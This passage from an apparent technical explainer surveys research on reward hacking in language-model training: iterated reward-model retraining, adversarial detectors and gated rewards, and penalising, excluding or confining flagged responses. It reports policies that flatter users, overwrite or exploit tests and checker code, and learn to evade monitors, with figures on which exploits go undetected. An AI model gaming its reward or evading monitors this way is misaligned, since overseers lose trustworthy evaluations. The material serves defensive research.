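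The comparisons were not mined, so they included easy ones. The gold model supplied both the labels and the gold score, so no label was wrong. The experiment therefore shows what repeated retraining can achieve without contamination.

Over-optimization shrank with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, but in the fourth round it was still positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth in every version tested.

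Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on all the accumulated comparisons, on the newest 1,000, and on a sample of about 1,000 from all rounds. Training on everything worked best, which is a reason to keep old mined pairs when adding new ones. But even the newest 1,000 comparisons alone produced a much better reward model than the first round's, without using more data. The improvement must therefore have come from which responses were compared. The responses came from a policy that had already optimized against an earlier reward model, so they covered the region where that model's scores had become unreliable.

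The policy's starting point also mattered. Restarting from the original model in every round was most reliable. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy never recovered from over-optimizing in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting partway between the two gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Correcting a reward model therefore doesn't repair a policy that has already exploited it, so the budget for a new round should normally include training a new policy.

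These results come from very small reward models, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and the first one was trained on only 1,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models were barely better than chance with so little data, so the first round may have left more room for improvement than usual.

### Training a detector on the attacks

Engineers can also use mined responses to train a separate detector instead of retraining the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, an attacking policy and a detector train against each other while the reward model stays fixed. Then the detector reduces the rewards of suspicious responses while an ordinary policy trains.

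The attacker starts as a copy of the ordinary starting policy. If p is the detector's probability that a response is genuine, the attacker earns

r(x, y) + 0.5 · log p,

minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. A response that the detector considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05 points, while one it considers 10% likely loses 1.15. The attacker therefore searches for responses that score highly and also pass as genuine.

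The detector is a small neural network whose input is h, the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score, rather than the response itself. Two responses can have the same score but very different values of h. Beigi and colleagues found that, among responses scoring above 0.85, h separated good responses from exploits, while the score hardly did.

Beigi and colleagues train the detector on good responses and exploits. The good responses are chosen responses from the preference data that also passed a task-specific check. The exploits come from the attacker, but some of the attacker's responses are good. The paper reports a "verified exploit yield" of 0.71. If this is the share of the attacker's responses that turned out to be exploits, using all of them as negatives would mislabel 29% of them.

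### Filtering the detector's negatives

Their filter combines two measurements. Let r* be the score of the attacker's response, r⁺ that of the chosen response and r⁻ that of the rejected one, with the same marks for h. Then

excess = max( 0, (r* − r⁺) / |r⁺ − r⁻| )

alignment = cosine between (h* − h⁻) and (h⁺ − h⁻)

suspicion = (1 − alignment) · excess.

Suspicion is high when a response outscores the chosen one and differs from the rejected one in an unusual way. In the train question, if A is the chosen response, D the rejected one and C the attack, the excess is (3.0 − 2.0)/3.0, or 0.33. If C's alignment is 0.1, its suspicion is 0.30. A good answer with the same score and an alignment of 0.9 would have a suspicion of only 0.03.

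The filter needs no second reward model, but it may flag an excellent answer that is unusual, or miss an exploit that exaggerates whatever made the chosen response win. If that response was longer, for instance, padding may move h roughly along the preference direction. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with this direction may need other remedies.

They tested the filter by training detectors on different sets of negatives. The second column gives the AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. The other columns show how a policy behaved after training with each detector. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave in when a user disputed a correct answer, and code gaming is how often it exploited visible tests instead of solving the problem.

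| Negatives used to train the detector | AUC | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.58 | 49.2% | 39.6% |
| Unfiltered attacks | 0.74 | 40.3% | 27.9% |
| Filtered by alignment only | 0.70 | 41.0% | 25.8% |
| Filtered by excess only | 0.78 | 38.1% | 21.7% |
| Filtered by both | 0.82 | 36.4% | 18.4% |
| Verified with task-specific measures | 0.80 | 37.2% | 19.8% |

Filtering by excess alone selects the hardest negatives, those that most outscore the chosen response, and gives more than half of the benefit. The full filter did slightly better than verified labels, possibly by chance or because its negatives were more informative.

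The detector is also trained on old attacks, which keeps it from forgetting them, much as stored attacks do in APRM. A buffer holds up to 1,000 hard negatives, which are responses that the filter flags as suspicious but the detector still accepts. When the buffer is full, those the detector now catches are removed. Code gaming was 25.0% with a buffer of 250 responses, compared with 18.4% with a buffer of 1,000.

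Beigi and colleagues also limit the detector's updates so that it doesn't get too far ahead of the attacker. For the first 200 steps, the detector updates once for every five attacker updates. After that, it updates only while its average confidence in the attacker's recent responses is above 50%.

### Using the detector to reduce rewards

In the second stage, the detector stays fixed and an ordinary policy trains on the gated reward

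r(x, y) · p^γ,

with γ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. At γ = 2, a response with p = 0.9 keeps 81% of its reward and one with p = 0.2 keeps 4%. On high-scoring test responses, genuine ones kept 79% to 82% of their reward on average and exploits 5% to 7%.

The detector misclassified between 4% and 9% of each group in that test. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, above the table's average of 0.82, so the test responses were probably easier to tell apart.

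This only works if zero is a low score, as with the positive-unlabelled gate for robots. The reported scores of around 0.9 suggest that Beigi and colleagues used a positive scale, on which zero is low.

They compared the detector with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on their own attacker's responses. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Solved on hidden tests |
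|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacks | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Detector | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the attacks closely resembles the basic defense, because the attacker had searched for high scores. It prevented 73% of the increase in sycophancy that ordinary training caused, but only 46% of the increase in code gaming. The detector prevented 93% and 73% of these increases, respectively. It reduced helpfulness very little, whereas retraining lowered it by nearly 9 points. The ranking was the same for two other models of about this size.

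Beigi and colleagues say the difference arises because a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model, while the detector keeps checking responses throughout training. But the detector is also fixed during policy training, so a policy could in principle get around it too. Other differences may matter more. The detector was trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it, while the reward model was retrained only afterwards. The detector's genuine examples had also passed a check, and its output can reduce a reward without changing how the reward model ranks ordinary responses.

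The comparison also favors the detector somewhat, because Beigi and colleagues chose γ partly by its effect on the same measures. A fairer test would repeat the retraining for several rounds and give both methods the same verified examples.

The detector protects better against new exploits when they resemble the ones it was trained on. A detector trained only on sycophancy cut the average response from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as much as one trained on length. But it reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, whereas one trained on code reduced it to 19.6%. An attacker rewarded only for gaming code also became more sycophantic, with its sycophancy rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training one detector on all three exploits worked almost as well as training three separate ones. All of these tests used exploits that the researchers had already thought of.

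### Penalizing flagged responses or leaving them out

Once a judge or detector flags a response, engineers can lower its reward or leave it out of the update. For example, in a group of four answers to a coding problem, code that runs earns 0.5 points and passing the tests earns another 3. Two of the answers cheat, and the detector catches one of them. The table shows each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group average) when the flagged answer gets a 3-point penalty and when it is left out before averaging.

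| Answer | Reward | Advantage, no defense | With a penalty | With the flagged answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | −2.25 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Honest and correct | 3.5 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Cheating, flagged | 3.5 | +0.75 | −1.5 | none |
| Cheating, missed | 3.5 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

Penalizing the flagged answer during training makes it less likely, while leaving that answer out of training only stops it from becoming more likely. Both defenses strengthen the push toward the missed answer, and here the penalty strengthens it more.

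Whether it works better to penalize flagged answers or leave them out therefore depends on why the detector misses some cheating. Suppose it catches a random 90% of answers that all cheat in the same way. Using the advantages in the table, the average push on that way of cheating is 0.9 · (−1.5) + 0.1 · 1.5 = −1.2 with the penalty. When flagged answers are left out, it is 0.1 · 1.0 = +0.1, so cheating can still grow slowly. If the detector misses one way of cheating every time, training encourages it under either defense.

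Two experiments support this distinction. In both, the policy solves number puzzles and can cheat by changing the code that checks its answer. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers had information about which responses were cheating. Penalizing cheating during reinforcement learning and removing cheating examples from the earlier fine-tuning data each suppressed hacking and preserved more puzzle-solving ability than the other remedies tested. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the penalties also cut hacking on a separate set of coding problems from 38% to 15%.

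*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a monitor that recognized only one of the three ways to cheat. Penalizing flagged responses eliminated that one, but the policy then cheated in another way on about 26% of its attempts. In six smaller environments, the policies kept hacking whether flagged responses were penalized or left out, almost always in forms that the monitor missed.

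In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared the two defenses with more realistic detectors. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding problems whose tests it could overwrite, with ten runs per setting. Weak penalties didn't stop the hacking. Stronger ones worked more often, but in the strongest setting, where the penalty grew with the detector's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only incorrect answers.

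Penalizing the responses a detector flags can also teach a policy to evade the detector, so Wong and colleagues recommend leaving those responses out of training when the detector reads the policy's internal activations. Some runs that did this still ended in hacking. When the detector was a language-model judge, leaving flagged responses out worked no better than penalizing them.

A penalty also has to make cheating earn less reward than an honest attempt. Wong and colleagues used the rewards in the example above. With a detector that is right 90% of the time and errs at random, cheating earns an average of 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8. A policy that solves 35% of the problems honestly earns about 1.25, after penalties on the 10% of attempts that the detector wrongly flags. At the initial success rate of 20%, an honest attempt also earns only 0.8, so the penalty doesn't favor honesty. Honest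 attempts earn more on easier problems. Even without a detector, the share of runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60% on a set where the model solved 49% of the problems at the start.

Wong and colleagues recommend setting detectors to flag more responses, even though this causes more false alarms. During policy training, every missed exploit earns full reward and becomes more common. The opposite setting works better for choosing negatives to retrain a reward model, because there wrongly flagged good responses do more harm than missed bad ones. A team that uses one judge for both jobs should therefore require stronger evidence to select a negative than to penalize a response during policy training.

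They applied several of these changes together in two other tasks. One rewarded a medical assistant for agreeing with patients, and the other rewarded biographies for including many facts. Using a stronger judge, a lower threshold and easier training problems reduced sycophancy by 23 percentage points and invented facts by 86, compared with using no detector. Without these changes, the same kind of defense had not helped in the biography task. A detector based on activations reduced invented facts by only 9 points, because it caught just 30% or so of the hacks that emerged in training.

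### Confining what the policy learns from flagged responses

Ward and colleagues propose a third use for flagged responses. They add two small sets of parameters to the policy. Ordinary responses update both sets, while flagged ones update only the second. Ward and colleagues delete the second set after training. Flagged responses keep their full reward, so a missed exploit earns no more than a flagged one, and training puts little pressure on the policy to switch to exploits that go unflagged.

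On the number puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen policy cheated on up to 38% of its attempts during training. After the deletion it almost never cheated, and its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. The separation mattered, because when all responses updated both sets, the policy still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the second set was deleted.

The method can fail if the policy starts cheating on every attempt, because training then has no honest solutions to reinforce. Deleting the second set can also remove useful skills, since ordinary responses update it too. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail, and they used simple rules as monitors in reinforcement learning. They did not test the method on a learned reward model's errors, where the responses to flag would be the same false positives that mining collects.
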